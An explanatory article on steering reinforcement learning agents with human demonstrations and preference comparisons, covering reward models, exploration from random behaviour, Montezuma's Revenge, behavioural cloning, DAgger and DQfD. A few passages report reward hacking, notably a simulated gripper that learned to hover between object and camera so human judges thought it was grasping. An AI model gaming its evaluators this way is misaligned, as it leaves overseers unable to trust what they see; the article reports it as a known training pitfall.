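# Demonstrations and preference comparisons: how reinforcement learning agents are steered out of early random behaviour

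## Reinforcement learning when nobody has written the reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number (the reward) that measures how well it is doing, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. At the beginning of training it acts almost at random. If a programmer has written a rule for calculating the reward, as the makers of a video game do when they write its scoring rules, training can in principle run with nobody watching. For many tasks nobody has written such a rule, so people have to tell the agent what to do. Two established ways to do this are showing it the task (demonstrations) and watching pairs of its attempts and picking the better one (pairwise comparisons).

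### The loop and its vocabulary

At each time step, the agent receives an observation from its environment, such as an image of a game's screen or the readings of a robot's joint sensors, and responds with an action. The environment then changes state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from an observation. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training makes many small changes to the network's weights. A policy can involve chance, so that an agent given the same observation might go left seven times in ten and right the other three. A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions from one stretch of behaviour, and an episode is a stretch with a natural start and finish, such as a whole game.

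A reward belongs to a single step. Training aims at something longer, the return, which adds up the rewards along a trajectory and counts later ones for less. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, give the standard definition, which written out is

J(π) = E[ r(s₀) + γ·r(s₁) + γ²·r(s₂) + … ]

Here π is the policy; s₀, s₁, s₂ are the states the agent passes through; r is the reward; and E is the average over all random outcomes. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast rewards lose value with delay.

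A toy robot starts at one end of a corridor of five squares, with a charging point at the other end, and can step left or right. The reward is 1 when it reaches the charging point, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ is 0.9. If the robot goes straight to the charging point, it arrives after four steps and the return is 0.9⁴, about 0.66. If it wanders and arrives after ten steps, the return is 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35. A policy that produces each of these trajectories half the time has an expected return of about 0.50, and a policy that never leaves the first square has a return of 0. If γ were 1, both trajectories that reach the charging point would have a return of 1, so only the discounting favours speed here.

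Learning algorithms raise the return in two broad ways. Policy-gradient methods change the policy's weights directly, so that actions which led to high returns become more likely. Value-based methods train a network to estimate the return from taking each available action now, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. DeepMind used a value-based method, the deep Q-network (DQN), to train agents to play Atari video games.

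### Tasks without a usable reward

In the corridor, one line of code defines success. Success is nearly as easy to define in a video game. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) uses the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge as its running example. The state is the screen image (or the last few images), the agent chooses from a fixed set of joystick actions, and the reward is the points the game engine awards.

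*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A programmed reward for such tasks has to be a function of the robot's sensors, and no sensor directly measures whether a table is tidy. A programmer could reward something measurable that roughly goes with tidiness, such as having fewer objects on the table in view of the camera, but an agent that pushed everything onto the floor would then score very well. Other tasks have measurable parts but no obvious way to weigh them against each other. According to the encyclopedia entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, engineers often spend a good deal of effort adjusting a reward until maximising it produces the behaviour they want. Robot swarms raise another problem, which motivated Akrour and colleagues. The designer knows what the swarm as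 a whole should do, but this doesn't determine what each robot should be rewarded for.

People can sometimes write a reward even for a task that is hard to specify. The best-known example in this literature is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated robot with one leg. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the backflip as "simple to judge but challenging to specify", but OpenAI's researchers did write a reward for it in two hours. Their formula multiplies the speed at which the body rolls backwards by a factor that grows with the body's height, the work of its joints and, slightly, its backward slide. The robot flipped, though in their opinion much less elegantly than one they had trained from human judgements. This comparison covers only one behaviour, and the people who judged it had invented the method of training from human judgements. Still, the formula has no term for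 a clean landing, and adding one might take an afternoon.

Sometimes a reward exists, but for a different behaviour from the one the trainers want. The Atari driving game Enduro, for example, gives points for overtaking. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes an agent whose trainers wanted it to drive alongside the other cars, so the game's score was useless for teaching that goal.

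The usual remedy is a reward model, a neural network trained on human feedback that takes in an observation (in some designs the action too) and outputs a number. The learning algorithm uses this number in place of the environment's reward, and the rest of the loop stays the same. Having a person supply the number at every step isn't practical because agents need so much experience. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), each agent trained for 50 million steps, or more than 900 hours of play at the game's normal speed. A reward model can learn from a small sample of human judgements and then rate the rest of the agent's experience.

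### Showing and judging

A demonstration is a trajectory in which a person performs the task. The person takes the game controller, steers the robot by remote control or moves its arm by hand, while a computer records each observation together with the action the person chose. The person therefore has to be able to do the task with whatever controls the agent's body allows, and often they can't. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, mention simulated helicopter piloting, which takes an expert, and the many robots that have more actuators (motors and the like) than a simple interface can control. Christiano and colleagues give a similar example of a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one.

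To make a comparison, the person only has to recognise the better of two results. They watch two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and say which is closer to the goal. The interface that Leike and colleagues show has buttons for left, right, a tie and "can't tell". Each recorded judgement is one label. Zhang and colleagues liken the person to a sports coach, who usually can't perform at the athlete's level but can still give useful feedback.

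People can misjudge a result even when they understand the task. OpenAI reports that a simulated robot meant to grasp objects instead learned to place its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it looked to the human judges as if it was grasping. The judges couldn't see depth, so the researchers had to add thick white lines to the scene to help them estimate distance.

Comparisons demand less of the person than demonstrations do, but they also provide less information. A plain choice between two clips carries at most one bit, and Ibarz and colleagues estimate that comparisons yield a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time. A demonstration records an action at every step. Their demonstrations include four games of Beamrider, a shooting game, played by an expert game tester, and these contain 38,665 recorded steps. Demonstrations can also be ready before training begins, because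 they don't depend on the agent. People can start making comparisons only once the agent has begun to act, because they are comparing its own attempts, and they have little to choose between if both attempts are senseless.

### A short history

Researchers used demonstrations before preference comparisons. Behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to repeat the demonstrator's actions, dates to the late 1980s. In 2000, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposed using demonstrations to infer a reward that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour, assuming that behaviour is already good. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which finds the behaviour that maximises a given reward. More than one reward always fits; a reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes any behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell therefore picked, among the rewards that fit, one that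 separates the observed behaviour as sharply as possible from worse alternatives.

Early work on learning from human judgments used scores. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, had people train an agent to play Tetris by rating its moves, and in 2009 they described the general framework. The agent fits a model to the trainer's positive and negative signals and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. It doesn't add up future ratings as an ordinary agent adds up rewards, because Knox and Stone assume that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the methods that companies now use to train language models, counts TAMER among the earliest work similar to those methods.

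Methods that learn from rankings of behaviour followed within a few years. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) had a robot perform a candidate policy and asked an expert to rank the performance against earlier ones. They fitted an estimate of the return to the rankings, used it to construct the next candidate, and repeated the process. They tested the method only on small problems, first with one robot in a maze and then with two robots interacting. *APRIL* (2012) added a way of choosing which candidate to show, so that the expert had to make fewer rankings. Both methods had the expert judge whole trajectories. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli instead used pairs of short trajectories, typically ten steps long and always starting from the same state, reasoning that people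 find snippets easier to assess.

All of this work relied on small problems or hand-chosen features. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues instead used deep neural networks, one for the policy and one for the reward model. They moved to Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, compared with about four in the earlier ranking experiments. They still used short clips but no longer required both clips in a comparison to start from the same state, which is seldom possible in a real environment. Most of their judges were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. A version of TAMER with deep networks appeared at about the same time, and in 2018 Ibarz and colleagues combined demonstrations and comparisons in a single agent.

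### Test beds and the synthetic oracle

Experimenters test these methods on games because games come with scores. They hide the score from the agent, let the agent learn from human feedback alone, and then use the score to grade the result.

Most of this work uses two test beds. The first, the Arcade Learning Environment, is a collection of some sixty games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s. The agent sees the screen, which Ibarz and colleagues shrink to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and chooses among 18 joystick actions. Some games reward the player much more often than others. Points come steadily in Pong, whereas Montezuma's Revenge has very sparse rewards because the player has to get a long run of actions right before scoring. Ibarz and colleagues chose nine games, and included Montezuma's Revenge, Hero and Private Eye because an agent that explores on its own rarely makes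 much progress in them.

MuJoCo is a physics simulator for jointed bodies. Its standard tasks include Hopper, the two-legged Half-Cheetah and the four-legged Ant. The agent applies forces at the joints, and the programmed rewards are simple functions of distances, positions and velocities.

Hiding a reward from an agent takes care, because other signals can reveal it. Ibarz and colleagues painted over the part of the Atari screen that shows the score. In the robot tasks that Christiano and colleagues used, an episode normally ends as soon as the robot falls over, so an agent could learn from the endings alone that falling matters. They removed the early endings and added a penalty for falling to the hidden reward instead, so that the agent had to learn about falling from feedback. They also removed the standard penalty for using large forces, since a person watching a video can't see forces.

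Researchers can also use a hidden score to answer the comparisons. A synthetic oracle is a program that takes two clips, adds up the true reward in each, and picks the one with the higher total. If the totals are equal, it records a tie, which often happens in games with sparse rewards because both clips may have earned nothing. Wilson and colleagues had used a similar program earlier. It had access to a good policy for the task and picked whichever trajectory was closer to what that policy would have done, with some random error added. A synthetic oracle is free and can answer any number of comparisons, so researchers can repeat an experiment many times with different amounts of feedback. Most of the published Atari runs with demonstrations used one.

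Results with the oracle could overstate or understate how well the method would work with people. The oracle never misreads a clip or presses the wrong button, which makes the method look better than it would with human judges. But it compares clips only by the reward already earned. If the player moves towards a key in one clip and stands still in another, the oracle rates them equal, while most people would pick the first.

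### What counts as sensible behaviour

Raw scores are hard to interpret, partly because random play earns points in some games and none in others. Researchers therefore compare an agent's score with reference scores, the lowest of which is that of a random policy. To combine results across games, Ibarz and colleagues rescale the scores in each game so that a random policy's score is 0 and the best score from any of their own set-ups is 1. If random play earns 200 points and the best agent earns 1,200, an agent with 700 points gets a rescaled score of 0.5. A score of 1 matches the best result in that study, which may still be far below good human play.

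Christiano and colleagues instead compare their agent with one trained in the ordinary way on the true reward. This is the natural test of whether feedback can replace a programmed reward, and their stated aim was to come close to that agent's performance while using far less information. The remaining comparison is with a human player, usually the person who gave the demonstrations. "Superhuman" then means better than that player, who isn't always strong. Ibarz and colleagues, for example, describe their expert's results on Enduro as relatively poor.

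The backflip task has no score, so Christiano and colleagues stated the goal in ordinary language, had a person judge how well the agent met it, and published the videos.

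## Why an untrained agent acts at random, and for how long

### Where the first actions come from

A new policy network starts with random weights, so its first actions have nothing to do with the task. These actions aren't always evenly random, and their pattern depends on how the programmer draws the weights. For *How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice* (2020), researchers fed 5,000 made-up states to untrained policies and recorded the resulting actions. SAC, whose policy draws each action by chance, produced actions spread almost evenly over the permitted range. TD3, whose policy outputs one definite action to which the program adds a little noise, produced very different patterns depending on how the weights were drawn. If the network's outputs are too large for the robot's motors, the program reduces them to the limit, and the untrained robot spends much of its time pushing at full force.

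Starting habits of this kind can slow learning, so engineers often remove them. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) recommends making the weights in the policy's last layer 100 times smaller. The untrained policy then picks from nearly the same range of actions, centred on zero, whatever it observes. This change alone improved performance on a simulated humanoid by 66%.

Exploration rules deliberately add further randomness. An agent that always took the action with the highest current estimate might never find out that another action was better. Under the epsilon-greedy rule, the agent takes a uniformly random action with probability ε and the highest-rated action otherwise. In DeepMind's *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), ε started at 1, where the network has no influence on play, and fell steadily to 0.1 over the first million frames of a ten-million-frame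 run.

Policy-gradient methods usually rely on an entropy bonus instead. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probabilities. With 18 joystick actions, it ranges from 0, when one action is certain, to ln 18 (about 2.89), when all are equally likely. The programmer adds a small multiple of the entropy to the quantity that training maximises, which keeps the policy from settling too early. In *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020) count both rules among the most commonly used, despite years of work on more sophisticated ones.

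None of this would matter for long if training quickly corrected the policy, but training can only use differences in reward. After each attempt, a simple policy-gradient method changes the weights by

α · (G − b) · ∇ log π(a | s)

for each action a that the agent took in a state s. G is the return from the attempt, b is the average return of recent attempts, and α is a small step size. The last factor is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely. If every attempt earns the same, G equals b and the change is zero. Only the entropy bonus still acts on the weights, and it pushes the policy towards even randomness. Value-based methods stall too. They estimate an action's value as the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best next action, and if every reward so far has been 0, the estimates shrink towards 0 for all actions alike.

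### A corridor of twenty steps

Suppose a corridor is 20 steps long and the agent has two actions. In each square, one action takes it forward and the other sends it back to the start. The correct action varies from square to square, so the agent has to learn each square separately. The only reward is 1, at the far end. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) introduced this kind of problem as the "Blind Cliffwalk".

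A random agent gets each step right with probability 1/2, so it completes an attempt with probability

(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

The agent succeeds on average once in about 1.05 million attempts. Half of the attempts fail at the first step, so most are short, and the average wait is about 2.1 million steps. After 1.05 million attempts, there is still a 37% chance that the agent has never succeeded. Every additional square doubles the wait, so a corridor of 30 steps would take over a billion attempts on average. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) give the general rule that the time to a first reward grows exponentially with the number of precise actions required.

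Learning remains difficult after the first success. If the update raises the probability of the correct action from 0.50 to 0.55 in every square, the chance of completing the corridor rises nearly sevenfold, but only to 0.55²⁰, or about one in 156,000. A value-based agent typically stores its past steps and trains on random samples of them, so it rarely samples the single rewarded step among some two million others. *Prioritized Experience Replay* reports that choosing the stored steps in a good order sped up learning exponentially, but the choice came from an idealised program that no real agent would have.

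If the same agent instead receives a reward of 0.05 for every step forward, its first attempt either earns 0.05 in the first square or earns nothing, and within a few attempts it has seen both outcomes. The two actions now have different returns, so the policy starts to favour the correct one. Once the agent has learned the first square, it reaches the second on almost every attempt and learns that one the same way. An agent that always repeated a rewarded action and never repeated a failed one would need 11 attempts on average to complete the corridor, and 21 at most. A neural network learns in smaller increments and would need more attempts, but it can start learning immediately.

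The original corridor has a sparse reward, which arrives only after a long run of correct actions. The changed one has a dense reward, which arrives often enough to distinguish slightly better behaviour from slightly worse. That change was harmless, but making a reward dense can cause problems. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a household robot that has to reach a coffee machine. A reward on arrival is sparse, while a reward for getting closer in a straight line is dense but may lead the robot into a dead end. Dense rewards are also a common cause of reward hacking, in which an agent raises its reward by behaviour the designers didn't want, such as driving through a wall to get to the machine.

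### Why random actions cancel out

In the corridor, each mistake sends the agent back to the start. In most environments a mistake sets the agent back less, but random behaviour still makes almost no progress because each action tends to undo an earlier one.

If an agent on a long line steps left or right with equal probability, its average displacement after n steps is zero and its typical distance from the start is only √n. It gets about ten squares away in a hundred steps and about a hundred squares away in ten thousand. On an open floor with four directions, the chance of ten consecutive steps in the same direction is one in 262,144. Dabney and colleagues show the effect in a simulated grid where the agent's current policy is to walk straight down from the top. When the agent chooses a random action at most half the time (ε ≤ 0.5), it hardly ever leaves a narrow band around that path.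 Even when all its actions are random, it takes a very long time to visit the bottom corners.

Random actions look aimless to a person watching. In an Atari game, the agent chooses an action about fifteen times a second, so a character under random control mostly twitches in place. A simulated robot behaves similarly because the pushes on a joint reverse direction before a heavy limb has moved far.

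Dabney and colleagues addressed this by repeating each randomly chosen action for a random number of steps, which improved exploration in a wide range of environments. The method suits open spaces, where continuing in one direction leads somewhere new, but it would help little in the twenty-step corridor, where the correct action keeps changing.

### Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the standard hard case, the first reward is for reaching a key. The player has to climb down a ladder, get down a rope, climb down another ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. Salimans and Chen calculate the chance of reaching the key by multiplying the chances of completing each of these five stages. If each stage succeeded one time in ten, all five would succeed once in 100,000 tries. *Paused Agent Replay Refresh* (2022) gives the route's length as about 300 frames. The agent chooses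 an action every fourth frame, so it has to make at least 75 choices before it sees any reward.

*Atari-5* (2022) and *Agent57* (2020) list a score of 0 on the game for a random agent and about 4,753 for the average human. *Turning Sand to Gold* (2025) lists 25 for the random agent and 4,182 for the human. The key is worth 100 points, so an average of 25 would mean finding it in every fourth game. Other measurements suggest this is much too high for ordinary play from the start. Salimans and Chen report that uniformly random actions earn a reward about once in half a million steps, or more than nine hours of continuous play. Burda, Edwards and colleagues similarly report in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) that random play reaches the key once every few hundred thousand steps and escapes the first room once every few million.

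Random play therefore finds rewards in Montezuma's Revenge if it goes on long enough. Burda and colleagues point out that several agents without any special exploration method reliably reach about 2,500 points. But an agent that does well on other games can still fail on this one. In the *Agent57* table, MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plans ahead with a learned model of the game, scores 243,401 points on Ms. Pac-Man and 0 on Montezuma's Revenge.

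### When the reward model is untrained too

A reward learned from people could avoid the long wait, since people can favour progress that the programmed reward does not count. In Enduro, for example, the policy-gradient method A3C learns poorly from the game's score because random driving seldom overtakes another car. Christiano and colleagues found that their human judges tended to prefer any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on these judgements outscored A3C.

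But the reward model also starts with random weights, so at first it assigns arbitrary rewards to different screens. These rewards vary from one attempt to the next, so the learning algorithm begins to optimise noise, whereas a sparse reward of 0 everywhere would leave the policy unchanged. Christiano and colleagues also rescale the model's output to a constant standard deviation, which would magnify even tiny accidental differences to the size of a real reward.

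An agent might learn to stay in one corner because the reward model rates that part of the screen highly. If it never left, every clip would show the same corner, and no comparison would correct the rating. To guard against this, Christiano and colleagues first collected comparisons of clips from the untrained policy. In the Atari experiments, they then trained the reward model for 200 epochs (passes through the data) before the agent started learning, "to reduce the likelihood of irreversibly learning a bad policy". It isn't clear how often agents would have got stuck without this step, because they didn't include it when they tested the importance of components by removing them one at a time.

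The reward model also keeps changing as new comparisons come in, so a policy that stops exploring early may settle on behaviour that the model later rates badly. For the simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues used TRPO, a policy-gradient method that relies on limiting the size of each policy update to keep exploration going. They thought this limit might not be enough with a changing reward, so they adjusted the entropy bonus, the only standard TRPO setting they changed.

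Even if the reward model is trained first, the clips can show only what the agent has done. Ibarz and colleagues note that random exploration visits few kinds of situation, so the clips vary little and comparing them gives the agent little information. Their agents made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge from comparisons alone, and a rough calculation suggests why. Their largest budget was 6,800 comparisons, each between two 25-step clips, or 340,000 steps in all. Random play finds the key about once in half a million steps, so random clips would probably not have shown it even once. Ibarz and colleagues solved this problem with human demonstrations. PEBBLE, a later method, has the agent explore before anyone compares any clips.

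### Leaving random behaviour without human data

Agents can also move beyond random behaviour without demonstrations or comparisons, most easily when they have a dense programmed reward. *SLM Lab* (2019) compares random agents with trained ones on many tasks. The trained agents below learned with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, for 10 million frames on the Atari games and 2 million on the robot tasks.

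| Task | Random agent | PPO agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | −20.4 | 20.58 |
| Breakout | 1.26 | 443 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 13,460 |
| Hopper (robot) | 21.22 | 2,042 |
| Half-Cheetah (robot) | 0.83 | 1,960 |

A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, so the random agent wins a point in roughly every other game, which is enough to learn from. The fastest method in the comparison averaged a score of around 20 after a million frames, and the others needed at least two million to do so. In all these tasks, though, a programmer had written a reward that the agent receives often.

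AlphaGo Zero had a much sparser reward, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, which came only at the end of a game. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero* that earlier versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first trained on thousands of human games. AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and played only against itself. The agent in the corridor can fail a million times in a row, but when a program plays both sides of a game of Go, one side wins however badly both play, so the rewards differ from the first game on. The opponent also improves at the same rate as the learner, so the learner never becomes certain to win or lose.

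In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the training loop. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of possible continuations, guided by the network. This search usually finds a better move than the network would choose alone. Training then adjusts the network to predict both the search's choice and the eventual winner, and the improved network guides the next search.

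After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played like a human beginner, greedily capturing stones. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. A second run used a larger network and lasted about 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master, which had used human data, by 89 games to 11. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within a day.

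The program used no human games, but it needed the exact rules of Go to simulate continuations and determine the winner. Its successor AlphaZero repeated the result in chess and shogi, again "given no domain knowledge except the game rules", according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). *Learning to Play* (2026) calls the achievement remarkable but notes that it covers three games and that a network trained for one can't play another well. Unlike these games, a task such as cleaning a table has no opponent and no rule that determines a winner.

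For tasks without an opponent, researchers have tried rewarding novelty. Burda and colleagues' method, random network distillation, adds a bonus to the game's own reward:

bonus = ‖ f̂(x) − f(x) ‖²

Here x is the current screen, f is a network with random weights that never change, and f̂ is a second network that trains on the agent's experience to reproduce f's output. The error is small on familiar screens, because f̂ has trained on them, and large on new ones. The agent therefore receives a bonus for each new place it reaches on the way to the key, which in effect makes a sparse reward dense. The bonus fades as the place becomes familiar.

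With the bonus, the agent averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge, well above both the human average and the 2,497 points PPO averaged without it. Most of the runs took 1.97 billion frames, which is over a year of play at normal speed. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) later reported 12,437 points after one billion frames, also without demonstrations.

Burda and colleagues also trained agents on the bonus alone, with the game's score switched off. These agents consistently found more than half of the rooms on the first level, so an agent can move beyond random behaviour without any reward for the task. But the bonus rewards novelty, whether or not it has anything to do with what people want. Even agents that did receive the score often began jumping back and forth over a moving skull once they had collected the points they could reliably get. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous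 moments stay rare in the agent's experience and so keep earning a bonus. The method also does not explore well over long stretches. The first level has four keys and six doors, and the player has to save two keys for the last two doors. The agent rarely did so, because opening the nearer doors gives an immediate reward. On Pitfall!, another game with sparse rewards, the agent found no positive reward.

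Exploratory noise also disrupts what an agent has already learned, and Ecoffet and colleagues' Go-Explore addresses this weakness. Suppose an agent has learned the 75-action route to the key but still takes a random action one time in ten. It will complete the route without interruption only about once in 2,700 attempts, although many of the interruptions will do no harm. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations the agent has reached, grouping similar-looking screens together. It picks one, restores the game to that exact state, and then explores with random actions. Any new situation goes into the archive, so random actions have to cover only the short distance from a saved state to the next new one.

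The result is a list of actions that may fail if anything in the game varies. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore trained a policy on the best trajectories, in place of human demonstrations. That policy averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge. When they grouped situations by the character's room, position, level and keys instead of by how the screen looked, the average rose to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million.

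Go-Explore was also tested on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a specified shelf out of four, two of which were behind latched doors. The arm earned a reward only when the object was on the correct shelf, and PPO trained for a billion frames without earning one. Go-Explore found ways to reach all four shelves, and the policies trained on its trajectories succeeded in 99% of trials. It needed a simulator that could save and restore its state, a hand-made rule for grouping the arm's situations, and a programmed check that the object was on the right shelf.

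## Demonstrations: copying behaviour and inferring a reward

An agent can copy what a person did in a demonstration, or it can treat the person's behaviour as evidence of what they wanted and work towards that goal itself. Copying is simpler and more common. When rewards are sparse, it can also give the agent early successes that it would almost never reach through random play.

### Behavioural cloning

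Behavioural cloning turns imitation into an ordinary prediction problem. Given a recorded observation, the policy network outputs a probability for each action, and training adjusts its weights to minimise

L(π) = − Σ log π(a | s)

The sum runs over every recorded step, where s is the situation the person faced and a is the action they chose. With 18 joystick actions, an untrained network that gives each action the same probability has a loss of ln 18, or about 2.89 per step. Once it gives the recorded action a probability of 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.11. The trained policy can act immediately. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) points out that language models train on the same loss, with pieces of text as the actions.

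Cloning needs no reward, and the agent doesn't have to act while it trains. Sometimes the person doesn't have to operate the agent's body either. Zhang and colleagues describe a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, that learned to fly along forest trails from pictures taken by cameras on a hiker. Each picture was labelled with the direction the hiker walked.

In the twenty-step corridor, where a random agent succeeds about once in a million attempts, a single demonstration shows the correct action in every square. Suppose the network copies it imperfectly and gets each step right 90% of the time. It then completes an attempt with probability

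0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

or about one attempt in eight. Reinforcement learning now has successes to learn from. With an average return b of 0.12, a successful attempt has G − b = 0.88 and a failed one −0.12, so the policy-gradient update is no longer stuck at zero. If training raises the accuracy per step to 95%, the agent succeeds in 36% of attempts, and at 99% it succeeds in 82%. Length still matters, though. In a corridor of 100 squares, the policy with 90% accuracy would succeed only about once in 38,000 attempts.

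### How errors compound

Cloning is usually harder than it is in the corridor, where a mistake returns the agent to the start, a state the demonstrator has also visited. Suppose a wrong action instead leads into a side passage that no demonstrator entered. The network has no training data from the passage, so its next action is unreliable and may take the agent even further from the states in the demonstrations.

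If the clone errs on 1% of steps in the corridor and never returns from a side passage, about 2 of its 20 steps go wrong on average, counting the first mistake and every step after it. In a corridor of 40 squares, about 7 go wrong, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps. If each mistake affected only its own step, the averages would be 0.2 and 0.4.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that this is the general pattern in the worst case. Let C be the total cost of a policy over T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Let π_E be the demonstrator's policy, and let ε be the clone's error rate in the situations that the demonstrator visited. Then

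C(π) ≤ C(π_E) + T²ε

One factor of T appears because the clone has T chances to make its first mistake, and the other because a mistake can spoil up to T steps. For some tasks the clone's performance loss does grow this fast, so the bound can't be improved without further assumptions.

More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), a person steered a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. The clone kept falling off, and more laps from the person didn't reduce the falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and gave no examples of recovering from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so when the clone ended up right against one, it often got stuck there.

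Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. DAgger first trains a policy to copy the expert's demonstrations. That policy then acts in the environment, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. DAgger adds these labelled situations to the original data, trains a new policy on all the data, and repeats the process. Over successive rounds, the data come to include the situations that the agent's own mistakes lead to.

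On the kart track, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. After 5 rounds the policy almost never fell off, and after 15 it never did. The worst-case extra cost also shrinks, from T²ε to roughly uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to task length, but u can be as large as T if one mistake is fatal, and then DAgger's guarantee is no better than that of plain cloning.

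DAgger needs an expert who stays available throughout training. In the Mario experiment, the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, and it could supply 5,000 data points in each of 20 rounds. A person would have had to give 100,000 answers. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, say that relying on a constantly available expert is often impractical.

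### A bound that ignores the length of the task

The quadratic bound suggests that cloning must do badly on long tasks. Foster and colleagues showed that under certain conditions it needn't, even with no expert on call. Their bound for a policy trained on the log-likelihood loss above is

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π| / δ) / n

J is the expected total undiscounted reward, and R is the most reward an episode can bring. |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among, n is the number of demonstrations, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The number of steps doesn't appear in the bound, so with R = 1, a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, 1,400 demonstrations guarantee a shortfall of at most about 0.10 whether the task takes 20 steps or 20,000. Real networks can represent far more than a million policies, so this example only illustrates the form of the bound and doesn't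 predict how many demonstrations a robot needs.

The proof is based on whole trajectories instead of single steps. Until its first mistake, a clone visits only situations that the demonstrator could also have reached. The probability that the two disagree somewhere in an episode is therefore the same whichever is in control, and a disagreement can reduce the total reward by at most R. The log-likelihood loss keeps that probability low because it heavily penalises giving a low probability to any recorded action.

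The result depends on four conditions:

- The demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation.
- The demonstrator's policy is among those the network can represent.
- The network uses the same weights at every step, so that a longer task doesn't mean more to learn.
- The total reward stays within a fixed limit however long the task lasts.

If each step can bring a reward of up to 1, R and the bound grow in proportion to the length of the task, not to its square. If the demonstrator acts partly by chance, the shortfall may shrink only with the square root of the number of demonstrations, and it can again grow with the square of the task's length. Foster and colleagues also proved that, under the conditions above, no method that can consult an expert during training can beat the bound for every set of candidate policies.

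They tested the prediction on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, and on the Atari game Beamrider, and the clone's shortfall did not grow noticeably with episode length. In both cases the demonstrator was a neural network and the clone had the same design, which guarantees that the clone can represent the demonstrator's policy. Human demonstrators offer no such guarantee, because they may remember what happened a minute ago or recognise an object that is only a few grey pixels in the agent's input. The kart's controller was a linear formula applied to a picture of 25 by 19 pixels. It probably couldn't reproduce a person's steering exactly, so its failure doesn't contradict the new theorem. When the network can't match the demonstrator, the older kind of bound, which grows with task length, may still apply.

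### Deep Q-learning from demonstrations

If the task has a reward, an agent can start from a clone and improve by trial and error. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues at DeepMind adapted the deep Q-network for this purpose in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017) and called the method DQfD. The network estimates Q(s, a), the value of action a in situation s. DQfD trains it first on the demonstrations and then on a mixture of them and the agent's own play.

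Pre-training consists of 750,000 updates on small batches of demonstration steps, before the agent has taken any action. Ordinary value learning alone would go wrong here because a demonstration shows only the result of the action the person took. That leaves the network's values for the other actions arbitrary. Some of those values will be high, and because value learning bases each estimate on the highest estimate for the next step, the errors will spread backwards through all the estimates.

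DQfD prevents this with a large-margin loss, which pushes the value of the demonstrator's action above all the others:

loss = max over a of [ Q(s, a) + m(a) ] − Q(s, a_E)

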